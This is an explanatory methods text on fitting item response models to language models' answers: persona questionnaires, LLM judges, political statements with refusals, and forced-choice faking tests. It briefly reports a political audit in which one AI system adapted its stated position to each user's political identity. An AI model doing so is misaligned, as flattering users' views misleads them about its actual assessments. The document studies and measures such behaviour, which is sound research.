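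The researchers put 419 items to each of 18 models under all 1,250 prompts, one item at a time. They ranked the options by the probability the model assigned to each instead of sampling answers, so all the variation between rows came from the prompts. They explain that they needed this variation to compute correlations between tests.

The items included two questionnaires on the same five personality traits, one with 300 items and one with 44. If both measure the same traits, a prompt that scores high on extraversion in one should also score high in the other. The average correlation between matching scales was 0.00 for Llama 2 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and 0.82 for the version that was. For PaLM 62B, the correlations were 0.05 without that training and 0.87 with it. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.90.

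All of these models received the same biographies, so the biographies alone can't explain the high correlations. Recovering the expected structure shows that a model's answers respond to the intended trait. This is a useful check, but it doesn't measure the model's level of the trait when it has no persona. For example, models' answers to "I see myself as someone who is talkative" may match every persona perfectly, yet all the models may give the same answer without one. The item would then discriminate well between personas but not at all between models.

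The 1,250 rows also mix personas with paraphrases, since each biography appears in 25 wordings. Pooled correlations don't separate agreement between the questionnaires that comes from the biographies from agreement that comes from wordings affecting both. A researcher could separate the two using the full grid. If differences between biographies make up half the variance, the design-effect formula gives 1,250 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) ≈ 96, so the 1,250 rows are equivalent to about 96 independent ones.

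Serapio-García and colleagues then measured compliance directly by asking models for nine levels of a trait, combining adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score of Flan-PaLM 540B moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, compared with only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. In a table that pooled both models' personas, Flan-PaLM's would lie much further apart on the scale, because that model follows such instructions more closely.

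Four models also wrote social media posts in the same characters. A separate program scored the posts for personality, and its scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This is good evidence that an assigned character carries over from ratings to writing. However, the same prompt determined both the ratings and the posts, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be in people, and it is weak evidence of how the models would answer or write without a persona.

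### Prompt variants as items

Prompt variants can also be treated as items instead of respondents. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that grade texts and images. Each grading prompt had four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms. These versions are the items, and each text or image that the judge grades has a latent position, its quality.

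They fitted a graded response model to the ratings of each of seven judges. In their derivation, a judge under prompt p first forms an impression of text j,

Z_pj = θ_j + ε_pj

and then reports the band of the rating scale into which Z_pj falls. The noise ε_pj has a logistic distribution with scale 1/α_p, where α_p is the discrimination of the prompt. Its standard deviation is π/(√3 α_p), which is 1.81 for a discrimination of 1 and 0.60 for a discrimination of 3. The texts' own standard deviation is about 1. A high discrimination therefore means that ratings under this wording stay close to the quality that all four wordings have in common.

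θ can reflect a judge's biases as well as the quality of the text, so Choi and colleagues go too far when they call it the text's genuine quality. They fit the model to one judge's ratings at a time. If that judge prefers long answers under every wording, long answers get a higher θ, and all four prompts can still have high discriminations. In their results for images, for example, the estimated share of variation in θ that came from real differences rather than estimation error was between 0.80 and 0.96, but θ had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same images. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out such biases.

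The wordings also differed in how well they worked. Choi and colleagues measured how much the spread of θ among texts with the same rating changes from one wording to another, and regard a coefficient of variation below 0.1 as acceptable. The coefficient was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini on the fluency of news summaries, and at least 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on all six image criteria. No judge met the standards for both consistency and reliability on every criterion.

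This arrangement could help with value questions when a researcher has only one model. Each of many statements about lying would have a latent position, which is how acceptable the model rates it, and the prompt variants would be the items. The fit would produce a scale of statements for that model and show which wordings give different results from the rest. It could not compare the model with others, and it requires wordings that ask the same question. Choi and colleagues changed only a few words at a time and treat a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test.

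### Averaging over question forms

Most researchers want to compare models, so they treat variation in wording as a nuisance. The simplest remedy is to average the answers across wordings. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. They presented each scenario in six forms, combining three sentence templates with two orders of the actions. They sampled five or ten answers per form, using a fresh context for each question, and weighted the six forms equally.

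Averaging over the six forms gives the same probability, 0.5, for a model that always picks the first action listed and a model that is undecided in every form. The first model's probability of choosing a given action is 1 in three forms and 0 in the other three. Scherrer and colleagues therefore added a consistency measure, which is 1 for the undecided model and 0 for the one that always picks the first action. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain within each form but inconsistent between forms, partly because of the order of the actions.

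Equal weighting is not neutral either. Scherrer and colleagues point out that there is no established distribution of how users ask such questions, so the analyst has to choose one, and different choices can lead to different conclusions.

### A crossed model

Averaging removes some of the effect of wording but doesn't estimate its size. To do both, one can put every item to every model under every prompt and fit

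logit P = a_i(θ_m + u_mp − b_i) + v_pi

where P is the probability that model m says yes to item i under prompt p, and logit P is its log-odds. Without u and v, this is the 2PL with one latent position per model.

| Term | Meaning | Observations that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| a_i, b_i | Discrimination and location of the item | Many models answer the item |
| θ_m | Position of the model, averaged over prompts | The model answers several items under several prompts |
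| u_mp | How far the prompt moves this model along the scale | The model answers several items under each prompt |
| v_pi | What the prompt does to this item in all models | Several models answer the item under each prompt |

For the earlier item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a model at θ = 1 has a 0.68 probability of answering yes if the prompt has no effect. If a prompt moves the model by u = −0.6, the log-odds become 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.5) = −0.15 and the probability falls to 0.46. If the same prompt also makes this statement sound milder, with v = 0.4, the probability rises to 0.56.

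One could not tell u from v from that single answer, but they affect a full table of answers differently. A u of −0.6 lowers the log-odds in one model only, by 0.9 on items with a discrimination of 1.5 and by 0.3 on items with a discrimination of 0.5. A v of 0.4 raises the log-odds of one item in every model, as might happen if a paraphrase replaced "white lie" with "small kindness" in only one statement.

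If a study uses only one prompt, θ_m and u_mp always appear as a sum, and more runs cannot separate them. A second ambiguity arises when a prompt moves all models by the same amount, because equal values of u and values of v proportional to the discriminations describe the effect equally well. One convention is to make u average zero across models for each prompt, which puts the common movement into v. This choice does not affect comparisons between models that received the same prompts. The values of u and v must also average zero across prompts, or they would absorb part of θ and b.

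Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a simpler model of this additive kind to the ratings that 17 language models gave to 1,600 news summaries. The model has separate terms for summary quality, judge severity, criterion severity and the steps of the rating scale. It gives them all the same slope and has no term for combinations such as judge and criterion.

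Their results show why such combinations can matter. They called a summary hard to judge on a criterion if the ratings deviated from the model's predictions by more than the median amount. By this definition, 75 per cent of summaries were hard for the language models to judge on consistency with the source, but only 35 per cent were hard to judge on coherence. We would not expect so large a gap if the deviations were just noise.

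The crossed model needs at least one more term, because neither u nor v covers a model's tendency to agree unusually often with one particular statement. Estimating such a term, w_mi, requires the same model to answer the same item under several prompts. Repeated runs under one prompt are still useful, because they separate sampling noise from effects specific to one combination of model, prompt and item.

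### How many prompts?

Suppose that the models' positions have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the prompt shifts one of 0.6. Leave aside the error from having few items and few runs. Under a single prompt, the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences between models is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.64 / 1.00 = 0.64

This is also the correlation we would expect between the models' positions under one prompt and under another. A thousand runs per item would not improve it. If the researcher averages each model's position over ten prompts, the variance of the shifts falls to a tenth, and the share becomes

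0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36/10) = 0.64 / 0.676 = 0.95

With two prompts the share would be 0.78, and with five it would be 0.90.

The difference matters when ranking models. If two models' positions are 0.8 apart and the shifts are normally distributed, a single prompt puts the models in the wrong order about one time in six. The average of ten prompts does so about one time in 700.

These figures assume the ten shifts are independent. Prompts that differ only in a synonym or a line break will probably push a model in similar directions. If the shifts correlate at 0.5, averaging ten prompts reduces their variance only from 0.36 to 0.20, and the share is 0.76, slightly less than with two independent prompts. Varying the sentence frame, the option order and the instructions together is therefore better than collecting near-copies of one wording, provided the question stays the same.

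The formula is the same when personas replace paraphrases, but u is now what the experiment studies. If the personas spread the positions by a standard deviation of 2, differences between models make up only 0.64 / (0.64 + 4) = 14 per cent of the variance in a pooled table, so the estimated discriminations mostly reflect the personas. Averaging over personas doesn't recover a model's own position, because the average depends on which personas are included. For example, adding ten strict judges to the set would raise the average of every model that adopts that persona.

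The crossed model also uses one discrimination a_i for both θ and u, which assumes that an item's sensitivity to personas is proportional to its sensitivity to differences between models. For paraphrases, where u is small, a violation of this assumption may matter little. For personas the assumption is strong, but researchers can test it by fitting two discriminations per item, one for differences between personas within a model and one for differences between models without a persona. If the two sets are proportional, researchers can calibrate items on personas instead of on many models, and then apply the items to models. The test itself still requires many models to estimate the second set of discriminations.

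## How are political statements scaled when models often decline to answer?

The crossed model assumes that every language model answers every item. This assumption often fails for political statements, because developers train chatbots not to take sides. A chatbot asked whether abortion should be illegal may set out the arguments for each view without choosing one. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used one IRT model for whether a language model takes a position and another for which position it takes.

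### 105 statements and six models

The researchers wrote statements about US economic and social policy, based on an existing scale of conservatism for people. After eight experts and peers reviewed the wording, 105 statements remained. Some are plainly partisan ("Abortion should be illegal"), while others, such as the statement that the state should ensure healthcare for children, would find support in most parties.

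Wachter and colleagues trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of both ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on no more than a few dozen sample answers each. They also gave each version a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question. They instructed the left versions to answer in line with principles such as social justice and equality, and the right versions in line with principles such as family values and limited government. The untuned models had a neutral prompt. The March 2025 preprint did not report these prompts, but according to the published version, the system prompt accounts for most of the ideological slant. The tuned models are therefore similar to the personas in the last section.

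Each of the six models responded to each statement 105 times in its own words, giving 630 responses per statement. Another language model, Mistral Small, then sorted the responses into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". Wachter and colleagues chose 630 using a rule of thumb that calls for at least five rows per item, or 525 rows here. But the rule is meant for independent respondents, and 630 rows from six models may carry only as much information as about twelve independent rows.

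The paper does not report whether a model responded to all 105 statements in one conversation. Each prompt contained a single statement, which suggests that each was sent in a separate conversation. If so, the spread of each model's positions in the published histograms is noise. If the statements shared a conversation, part of the spread could come from early refusals influencing later answers.

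### A scale for declining

For the first scale, a response counts as 1 if the model declined and 0 if it took a position. The researchers then fitted a 2PL:

P(decline) = σ(a(θ − b))

A model with a high θ declines often, and an item with a high b is one that only such models decline.

The published formula has 1 − exp(a(θ − b)) in the denominator instead of the 2PL's 1 + exp(a(θ − b)). When a = 1 and θ is one unit above b, the published formula gives a probability of −1.58 instead of 0.73. The preprint has the same error. The error probably affects only the text, because the researchers fitted the model with mirt, a standard IRT package.

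| Model | Declined | Positions taken per run of 105 statements |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 7.8 |
| Left version | 0.42% | 104.6 |
| Right version | 1.66% | 103.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 47.2 |
| Left version | 3.54% | 101.3 |
| Right version | 12.56% | 91.8 |

The largest difference in this table is between tuned and untuned models. The tuned models were also prompted to give partisan answers, so the difference doesn't show how much the training itself reduced declining. Running the untuned models with the same partisan prompts would have separated the effect of training from the effect of prompting.

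Wachter and colleagues report an R² of 0.864 for this fit but do not define it. If it is the share of variance in declining that the fitted model explains, a high value is weak evidence that declining forms a graded scale on which statements differ in a consistent way. The six rates in the table differ so much that knowing which language model produced a response explains 60 per cent of that variance, without any information about the statements.

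θ measures only a tendency to decline, although the researchers call it an alignment score and a measure of ideological bias. The category behind it, "prefer not to answer", probably includes responses that weighed both sides as well as flat refusals, because Mistral had no separate code for them. The researchers deliberately left out a middle category because people use it for several reasons, including indecision and reluctance to reveal an opinion. They acknowledge that Mistral's coding still needs validation.

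### Partial credit for the remaining answers

For responses that took a position, Wachter and colleagues used the generalized partial credit model, another extension of the 2PL to ordered answers. The GRM from the first section compares all the categories from a given step upwards with all those below it. The partial credit model compares only neighbours. As Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, explains, its steps are conditional on the answer falling into one of two adjacent categories:

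P(Y = k | Y = k − 1 or Y = k) = σ(a(θ − δ_k))

The threshold δ_k is the latent position at which those two categories are equally likely. To get the probability of each category, one adds up the steps,

s_k = a(θ − δ₁) + a(θ − δ₂) + … + a(θ − δ_k), with s₀ = 0,

and divides exp(s_k) by the sum of these terms over all categories. The word "generalized" means that each item has its own discrimination a, which the original partial credit model fixes at 1.

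The item from the first section has a = 2 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. For a respondent at θ = 0.5, the four sums are 0, 3, 4 and 3. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those of the GRM and of a sequential model, which has the same parameter values but conditions each step on having reached the one before.

| Category | GRM | Partial credit | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
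| Disagree | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Agree | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Strongly agree | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Unlike thresholds in the graded response model (GRM), partial credit thresholds don't have to increase from step to step. If the threshold between "disagree" and "agree" is higher than the one between "agree" and "strongly agree", then "agree" is not the most likely answer at any θ. This could easily happen with language models that are instructed to be partisan and jump from disagreeing to strongly agreeing.

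The formula in the paper again has the wrong sign in the denominator, and it conditions on an answer of "at least" the lower category. Tutz shows that this condition belongs to the sequential family of models, which suits tasks that people solve in stages, such as working out (√49 − 9)³. Here too the software presumably fitted the model named in the paper, but anyone who programmed the printed formula would get thresholds with a different meaning.

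### Does a middle position show balance?

The left–right fit has an R² of 0.896. Wachter and colleagues show the positions as histograms and give no figures for individual models. They report that the tuned versions lie on either side of the untuned models, and conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies claimed.

The order alone can't support this conclusion. If the left version of ChatGPT were at −1, the right version at 1 and the untuned model at −0.6, the untuned model would lie between them but clearly to the left. We would expect almost any model to fall between a copy told to be left-wing and one told to be right-wing. The midpoint between the copies also doesn't have to be politically neutral, since one prompt may have a stronger effect than the other.

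The tuned versions also shape the items' parameters. The rates at which models declined to answer imply that these versions supply 88 per cent of the answers on the left–right scale, while the untuned ChatGPT supplies less than 2 per cent. An item's discrimination therefore mostly reflects how differently the left and right versions respond to it. The two items that Wachter and colleagues single out as most informative are the statements that everyone should get state-funded healthcare and that the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good. These items may be excellent for detecting a model tuned for propaganda, which is one of the study's stated purposes, but it is unknown whether they also distinguish between ordinary models, because the table contains only two of those. The researchers warn that the choice of baseline models strongly affects the results.

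Another difficulty is that ChatGPT's position rests on about eight answers per run. If the model answers mainly the uncontroversial statements, on which its left and right versions also agree, those answers carry little information about θ. The normal distribution that IRT software usually assumes for the positions would then pull the model's estimated position towards the centre, whatever its leaning.

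Wachter and colleagues also, unusually, read an item's direction from its location b, treating agreement as right-wing when b is positive and left-wing when b is negative. Normally the sign of the discrimination a gives the direction, and the location marks where on the scale opinions divide. For example, if only respondents far to the right reject the statement that abortion should be legal if the pregnancy seriously threatens the mother's health, the item might have a = −1.5 and b = 2. The chance of agreement is then 0.95 at θ = 0 and 0.18 at θ = 3, so agreement indicates a more left-wing position even though b is positive.

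Before fitting the model, the researchers reversed the coding of 53 items they considered left-leaning. If they chose correctly, every discrimination should be positive, so a negative one would suggest a coding mistake. The list looks doubtful in places, since it includes the statement that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful and omits one asking the government to ensure similar economic opportunities for everyone.

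They take a location far from zero as a sign of a sensitive topic, but one of their examples is "Parents and children must stay together as much as possible", which is not very sensitive. Since b = −d/a, a location can also be extreme because the item barely discriminates. With d = −2, an item has b = 1 if its discrimination is 2, but b = 10 if its discrimination is 0.2. A statement that left and right versions answer alike would have such low discrimination.

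### Missing, moderate or a trait of its own?

An analyst can leave a refusal out, count it as a moderate answer, or use it to measure a separate trait. To compare these options, suppose a language model declines 16 of 20 statements, gives the left-wing answer to three and the right-wing answer to one. Let every statement follow a partial credit model with the categories left, middle and right, a discrimination of 1 and thresholds at −1 and 1. An answer that takes a side is then right-wing with probability σ(2θ).

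| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Estimated θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | −0.55 | 0.58 |
| Middle category | −0.24 | 0.34 |
| Separate trait, fitted on its own | −0.55, plus 1.39 for declining | 0.58 for θ |

If refusals count as missing, θ solves σ(2θ) = 1/4. If they count as the middle category, the model's estimate moves more than halfway to the centre, and the standard error shrinks because the formula uses 20 answers instead of four. This is the most misleading of the three treatments because it makes a model that rarely answers look like a confirmed moderate.

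The value of 1.39 for declining is the log-odds of 0.8, assuming that all statements are equally easy to decline. Tutz's family of hierarchically structured models includes models of this kind, which have a yes/no split first and then an ordered scale on one branch. Wachter and colleagues estimated the two parts separately, so they in effect treated refusals as missing data on the left–right scale.

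We could also estimate both traits together and let them correlate. If both are normally distributed with variance 1 and we treat the 1.39 as known, the most probable θ is −0.42 with no correlation, −0.20 with a correlation of 0.5 (right-leaning models tend to decline more), and −0.59 with a correlation of −0.5 (left-leaning models tend to decline more). We would have to estimate the correlation from other models, and six are far too few.

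None of these treatments works if the model withholds some opinions more than others. For example, a model might give 15 left-wing and five right-wing answers if it answered everything, which corresponds to θ = −0.55. If it withholds 13 of the left-wing answers and three of the right-wing ones, two of each remain, and the estimate is 0 whether the refusals count as missing or as moderate. Adding a separate trait for declining doesn't correct the estimate unless the analyst already knows how declining is related to political leaning. Forcing the model to choose would supply the missing answers, but Wachter and colleagues cite evidence that models answer differently when they can't decline.

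Refusals depend on circumstances in ways that a single trait can't capture. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users with randomly assigned political identities asked about five topics and twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost nobody else. Gemma declined with every user, while GPT took a position with every user and adapted it to theirs. The contrast with ChatGPT 3.5's 92.55 per cent may be partly due to the pressing, but it also suggests that refusal rates soon go out of date. Language can matter too. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English.

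Timoneda records whether a system takes a position separately from what the position is, and counts an answer that takes no side as a refusal. The system therefore isn't scored on opinions it never expressed. However, this method is not a latent-trait model, and with five topics it gives each system a profile instead of a place on a common scale.

### Other political scales

Much of the work on models' politics uses no item response model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, a 62-item online questionnaire, in three languages. It averaged four runs per item and applied weights from earlier research to compute economic and social coordinates. The weights serve as item discriminations, but they are fixed in advance. The method therefore gives every model a pair of coordinates even if the items don't measure anything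 in common across models.

The choice of items can change where a model appears to stand politically. Timoneda cites one audit in which 25 of 26 models fell into the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums.

O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, used a language model as the measuring instrument instead of measuring its position. They asked GPT-3.5 to give US senators numerical scores, which correlated highly with scores based on the senators' votes. The result shows that the model can place politicians on a scale, but does not show the model's own position.

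The closest alternative to Wachter and colleagues' approach comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, they used ideal point estimation and anchored the scale with people instead of tuned models. They asked 43 language models to vote on 1,221 bills that members of Congress had voted on, and also gave them Supreme Court cases and survey questions. A position on this scale has a concrete meaning, such as voting like a moderate Democrat. However, this method assumes that a bill separates language models the same way it separates politicians, who also have party leaders and voters to consider.

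The prompts told the models to answer as a legislator, a judge or a voter, so Aldahoul and colleagues describe the results as positions in a role. They report that the main conclusions held when they left the role out. Models that looked moderate overall often took strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others, which cancelled out. Wachter and colleagues' single scale could hide the same pattern, because it combines economic and social statements. A model to the left on taxes and to the right on marriage would end up in the middle even if it answered every question.

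## How are graded ratings and forced choices modelled?

Wachter and colleagues had one language model sort other models' free-text responses into grades of agreement. More often, researchers ask the model for a grade directly, for example a number from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"), or show it two statements and ask which fits better.

A rating gives more information than a yes or no, especially about respondents far from the middle of an item. For the earlier item with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the four grades give 1.16 units of information about θ at θ = 0.5, compared with 0.79 if the researcher records only agreement or disagreement. At θ = 2, the figures are 0.42 and 0.07. Nearly every respondent there agrees, so a yes is weak evidence of their position, but the choice between "agree" and "strongly agree" still helps to estimate their θ.

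### Empty grades

This gain depends on respondents using the whole scale, and language models often don't. In an extreme case from Peereboom and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo always gave the same answer to the statements about sadistic cruelty. Any thresholds far enough above the respondent's position fit such answers, whatever the discrimination, so the answers can't be used to estimate either.

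More often, only some of the grades are empty. If nobody gives the lowest grade, any low enough value of the lowest threshold fits the answers about equally well, and the maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity. If nobody gives a grade in the middle, the GRM's estimates of the thresholds on either side of it coincide, so the grade has no width. In the partial credit model, one of those thresholds goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity.

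Bayesian software returns finite estimates in these cases, but they depend heavily on the prior. Suppose 100 respondents near θ = 0 all avoid the lowest grade of an item with a discrimination of 1. If the threshold between that grade and the next has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, its most probable value is about −4.0. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the same answers give about −5.2.

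Analysts usually merge an empty or nearly empty grade with its neighbour. In the GRM, this leaves the discrimination and the other thresholds unchanged, because each threshold concerns the probability of reaching a given grade or higher, which does not depend on how the lower grades are divided. In the partial credit model, merging changes the form of the model. If the lower two of three grades are merged, the log-odds of the top grade become s₂ − log(1 + exp(s₁)), which is no longer linear in θ.

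Whether a grade has enough answers depends on how many models use it, not on how many rows contain it. If a table covers 25 models with 30 runs each, and all 60 answers of "strongly disagree" come from two models, the threshold is estimated from what are effectively two data points, and merging that grade with another is probably better. The merged grades should lie on the same side of the scale, since combining "neither agree nor disagree" with "agree" would record indifference as an opinion. Every model also needs the same merged scale, or differences in coding will look like differences in position.

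Merging has a drawback, as the figures for θ = 2 show. If an item has a grade with few responses but other items in the questionnaire use the same scale, the thresholds can instead share a prior across items, as in the approach Bürkner prefers. If every model gives an item the same grade, neither method can make that item distinguish between the models, though the answer may still be worth reporting.

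### From ratings to choices

A model that gives the highest rating to both "I admit my mistakes" and "I comfort people who are upset" may still favour one when it has to choose. Forced choices also remove the effect of any general tendency to give high ratings. Researchers collected such choices from people before they collected them from chatbots. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) had at least five crowd workers pick the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs.

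The standard IRT model for such choices starts from the idea that each statement j has a latent utility for the respondent:

u_j = m_j + a_j θ_j + ε_j

Here m_j is the statement's general appeal, θ_j is the respondent's position on the trait that the statement measures, and a_j is the strength of the link between the two. The noise ε_j has a standard deviation of 1. The respondent chooses the right-hand statement R over the left-hand statement L if u_R is larger than u_L, so only the difference matters:

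u_R − u_L = (m_R − m_L) + a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L + (ε_R − ε_L)

Two independent noise terms with variance 1 have a difference with variance 2. Dividing by its standard deviation, √2, and using the logistic curve in place of the normal one gives

P(R) = σ((a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L)/√2 − κ)

where κ = (m_L − m_R)/√2 is the threshold of the pair. This is Thurstonian IRT, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published it in 2011. If respondents also grade their preference, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", each step has its own κ, as in the GRM.

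Suppose both statements above have a strength of 1.5 and equal appeal. A respondent at 0 on honesty and 1 on kindness then picks the statement about comforting people with probability σ(1.5/√2) = σ(1.06) = 0.74.

### Why not count the wins?

If each trait gets a point whenever one of its statements wins, one trait's score can rise only if another's falls. The table shows this for ten pairs like the one above, each with an honesty statement and a kindness statement.

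| Respondent | θ for honesty | θ for kindness | Expected honesty points | Expected kindness points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| F | 0 | −1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| H | −2 | −2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The points in every row add up to ten. E is two units above F on honesty but gets far fewer honesty points, because E is higher still on kindness. G and H tie, although G is four units higher on both traits. Since each extra honesty point means one fewer kindness point, the two scores correlate at −1 in any group, even if the traits are unrelated. With five traits whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between scores is −0.25. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, can't show which respondent has more of a trait.

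Fitting a Thurstonian model doesn't automatically solve this problem. All the statements here have a strength of 1.5, so the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two positions. Adding 4 to both of H's positions gives G's positions and doesn't change any of the probabilities.

G and H answer differently when the two statements have unequal strengths. If an honesty statement has a strength of 2 and the kindness statement a strength of 1, G picks honesty with probability 0.80 and H with probability 0.20. The difference is larger when one statement is reverse-keyed. When the choice is between "I comfort people who are upset" and "I bend the truth when it suits me", the probability depends on the sum of the two positions, and G picks the kind statement with probability 0.99 and H with probability 0.01. But any respondent who wants to look good will also pick the kind statement,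 so the pairs that measure the overall level best are also the easiest to fake.

### Fifty personas told to make a good impression

The most thorough test of item response models on chatbots concerns faking. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) compared ratings with choices between paired statements that were equally flattering. The statements came from a public questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each one was from 1 to 9. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, the two models' desirability ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

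An optimization program then chose 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair measure different traits, and their desirability differs by 0.03 on average and 0.18 at most. For example, the program paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Cut others to pieces" with "Dislike myself". No statement appears twice, which avoids the dependence between pairs that share a statement.

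Okada and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play 50 personas. They drew each persona's positions on the five traits at random and described them in words. Each persona answered the 60 statements both as seven-point ratings and as 30 graded pairs, once when told to be honest and once when told to give "a really good impression". The researchers fitted a five-trait GRM to the ratings and a Thurstonian model to the pairs, both with the 1.5 prior from the empty-grade example.

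Faking was measured for each model and trait as the average shift in θ between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. A positive value means a shift in the desirable direction.

| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Shifts across 9 models × 5 traits | All 45 in the desirable direction | Much smaller, often near zero |
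| Typical effect size per model, averaged over traits | Above 0.5 | 0.5 or less |
| Correlation of θ with the assigned profile, honest instruction | Often higher | Mostly 0.50 or more |

The models that faked most on ratings usually improved most with pairs, though some still shifted noticeably. The measure divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, so a small shift can produce a large effect if it is similar across personas. For example, an average shift of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an effect of 1.5.

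The pairs recovered the assigned profiles less well, but they were at a disadvantage because, as Okada and colleagues point out, the pairs yielded half as many answers. The researchers also acknowledge treating every combination of persona and instruction as a separate respondent. Each fit pooled all nine models and both instructions, so the same persona appears in up to 18 rows, and the item parameters mostly reflect differences between personas the researchers wrote.

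A more basic difficulty is that each of the 30 published pairs consists of two favourable statements or two unfavourable ones, once neuroticism is reversed so that a high score means calmness. Matching on desirability almost guarantees this. As with G and H, raising all five traits together then leaves the choices almost unchanged, except where statements differ in strength. The models faked on the ratings by raising all five together, so the shifts under pairs may be small partly because the format can't show a general improvement, whether faked or real.

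This would also limit how well the pairs can recover the profiles. The researchers drew the personas from a correlation matrix in which the favourable ends of the traits correlate at 0.31 on average, so about 45 per cent of the variance lies in how good or bad a persona is overall. A questionnaire that measured each persona's relative strengths perfectly but missed this overall level would correlate with the assigned traits at about √0.55 = 0.74, and doubling the number of pairs would not raise that limit.

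Matched pairs are better for studying a model's priorities, such as whether it puts honesty before kindness, than for comparing levels, such as which of two models is more honest. A researcher who needs levels could add some reverse-keyed pairs, though these are easier to fake, or collect ratings as well and compare the results.

### Must agreement rise with θ?

The models described so far can't represent a statement that respondents at both extremes reject. For example, on a scale from left (negative) to right (positive), a respondent on the far left may reject "The tax on high incomes should rise by one percentage point" because the increase is too small, and one on the right may reject it because they oppose any increase.

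Models with a curve that rises and then falls are called unfolding models. David Andrich published one in 1988, and James Roberts and colleagues published a general version for graded answers in 2000. The simplest curve of this shape multiplies two 2PL curves:

P(agree) = σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

The first factor is the chance that the respondent does not reject the statement from the left, and the second is the chance of not rejecting it from the right. With b_l = −1, b_u = 1 and a = 3, the probability of agreement is 0.91 at θ = 0, 0.50 at θ = ±1 and 0.05 at θ = ±2.

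A 2PL fitted to such answers will give misleading results that depend on the group of language models. If the models are spread evenly around the centre, the estimated discrimination is close to zero and the statement looks useless, though it may be one of the few that can identify a centrist. If all the models lie between −2 and 0, the discrimination is positive because those further right agree more, and if they all lie between 0 and 2, it is negative because those further right agree less. A moderate statement would seem uninformative in a group like the one in Wachter and colleagues' table, which has left-leaning and right-leaning copies of the same models.

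A researcher can check for this by plotting each language model's share of yes answers to an item against its position estimated from the other items. With only six models, a hump might be a single point. An unfolding model also needs items in different places on the scale, because a no to the tax statement could come from a language model at either end, and only its answers to other items can show which.

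Rewording the item as a choice may avoid the problem. In the derivation that Seo and colleagues use for votes, the preference for one outcome over the other is linear in θ. The probability of choosing a one-point rise over no change should therefore either increase or decrease steadily from left to right, even if agreement with the rise on its own does not. This can fail when a respondent uses the choice to object to both outcomes, as the Squad did in its protest votes.

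### Bands of acceptable behaviour

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-sided curve to propensities, its term for systematic tendencies such as risk aversion. The curve describes success on a task rather than agreement with a statement. In one item, a researcher chooses between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 and a 75.2 per cent chance of $515. The first option has the highest expected value, but a strong taste for risk would lead to the third. In other items, too much caution leads to the wrong choice.

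Each item has a band of propensity levels, from b_l to b_u, within which success is likely. As b_u goes to infinity, the curve becomes the ordinary 2PL. A single midpoint could not replace the band, because the midpoint can be 0 both for an item that requires exact neutrality and for an item on which the propensity makes no difference.

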